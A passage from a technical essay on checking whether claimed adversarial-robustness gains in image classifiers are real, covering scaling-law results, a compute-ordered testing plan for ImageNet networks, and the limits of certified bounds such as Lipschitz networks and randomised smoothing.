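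A plain network has since done better. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) concluded that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it trained on. With the same training compute, they trained a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and reached 71.59%. They also used better synthetic images, so network size doesn't explain the whole improvement. Together, the better use of data and compute added 0.90 points, more than twice the gain from the redesign. The redesign might improve this recipe too, but the published scores don't show whether it would.

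A gain of 38 pictures could also come largely from attacked pictures that no longer clearly show the labelled object, for which the original label is no longer a fair standard. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled their best network. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object.

### A testing order for ImageNet

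Testing a network takes far less computation than training it, so researchers can rule out most false gains before starting new training runs. The estimates below count forward passes and, following Debenedetti and colleagues, treat a backward pass as two forward passes. They assume about 1.28 million training pictures and 5,000 test pictures, 58% of which the network still classifies correctly under the original attack. The testing estimates are for one network, and the training estimates are for all six runs.

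| Step | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Count the disagreements in saved AutoAttack results | almost none |
| Plant adversarial examples for 512 pictures and run a 100-step attack | 0.7 million |
| Attack the surviving pictures for 500 steps with a method suited to the layer | 4 million |
| Transfer 100-step APGD perturbations from the base model, using three losses | 5 million |
| Attack the surviving pictures for 100 steps, averaging 20 gradients per step | 17 million |
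| Rerun AutoAttack with the same code for both networks | 34 million |
| Train both networks with three seeds each, for 50 epochs | 3,500 million |
| Train both networks with three seeds each, for 300 epochs | 21,000 million |

If the lead disappears at any step, there is no need to pay for the next one. Every attack should run on both networks.

The adapted attack takes less compute than AutoAttack and is more likely to expose a masking layer, so compute is no reason to leave it out. Running it on all 50,000 validation pictures would take at most 75 million passes, about 2% of the compute used by the six shorter training runs. If the networks disagreed at the same rate as in the 150-to-100 example, the standard error would fall from 0.32 to 0.10 points. Pictures that helped choose a checkpoint would have to be left out. Shorter attacks are useful for discarding bad designs but can't show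 whether a gain of one or two points is real, because their own error can be that large. Singh and colleagues found that their 40-step screening attack was 1 to 2 points off the full AutoAttack result.

*RobustBench* reports that AutoAttack takes 1.6 hours on one V100 graphics processor for an ImageNet ResNet-18, and longer for larger and more robust networks. Debenedetti and colleagues gave no confidence intervals because training one large WideResNet on CIFAR-10 took more than 16 days on four V100s. Singh and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on A100s, a newer processor, for their whole study.

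Few groups have enough compute for six full-length ImageNet runs. Six 50-epoch runs take about as much compute as a single 300-epoch run, and they would at least show whether the gain exceeds the variation between seeds. A single long run of each network could then test whether the gain persists with longer training.

### What certified bounds can add

Certification could in principle settle the question without any attack. If L is certified accuracy, a proven lower bound on true robust accuracy, then

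L(new) − A(base) ≤ ΔR ≤ A(new) − L(base)

If the new network's certified accuracy is higher than the base model's accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε, the new network is certainly more robust on those test images. With a base model at 57% under AutoAttack, the new network would need more than 57% certified accuracy, and no current method comes close to that on ImageNet.

One approach limits how fast the network's output can change. If the output moves by at most K for each unit of ℓ2 distance in the input, a two-class network with margin m keeps its prediction within a radius of m/K. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that computing such a certificate takes only one forward pass, and that the gap between certified and measured robustness has been narrowing. For an ordinary network, though, multiplying the limits of all its layers usually gives a K so large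 that the radius is useless. Designers therefore have to build the whole network around the bound, and a certificate for that network doesn't apply to a ConvNeXt with a new stem.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Its ImageNet networks have 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1. An ℓ∞ attack at ε = 4/255 can change all 150,528 values of an image by that amount, for an ℓ2 distance of 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1. A certificate at radius 1 therefore guarantees the prediction only against ℓ∞ attacks up to about ε = 0.66/255, a sixth of the usual 4/255.

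Randomised smoothing works with any architecture. It classifies many noisy copies of a picture and certifies a radius from how consistently one class wins. For ℓ∞ attacks, *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that the certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for a wide class of noise, where d is the number of pixel values. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) found the same limit for any method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) showed that the required noise eventually obscures the picture as d grows. Even where smoothing works, the certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original network.

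Certificates are more useful in small experiments. Researchers could put a new layer into a small network designed for certification, then compare the certified accuracy with the accuracy under attack. The attack can't overestimate robust accuracy by more than the difference between the two. A difference below one point would be good evidence that the attack works on the layer in that network, but it wouldn't prove that the same attack works on an ImageNet model.
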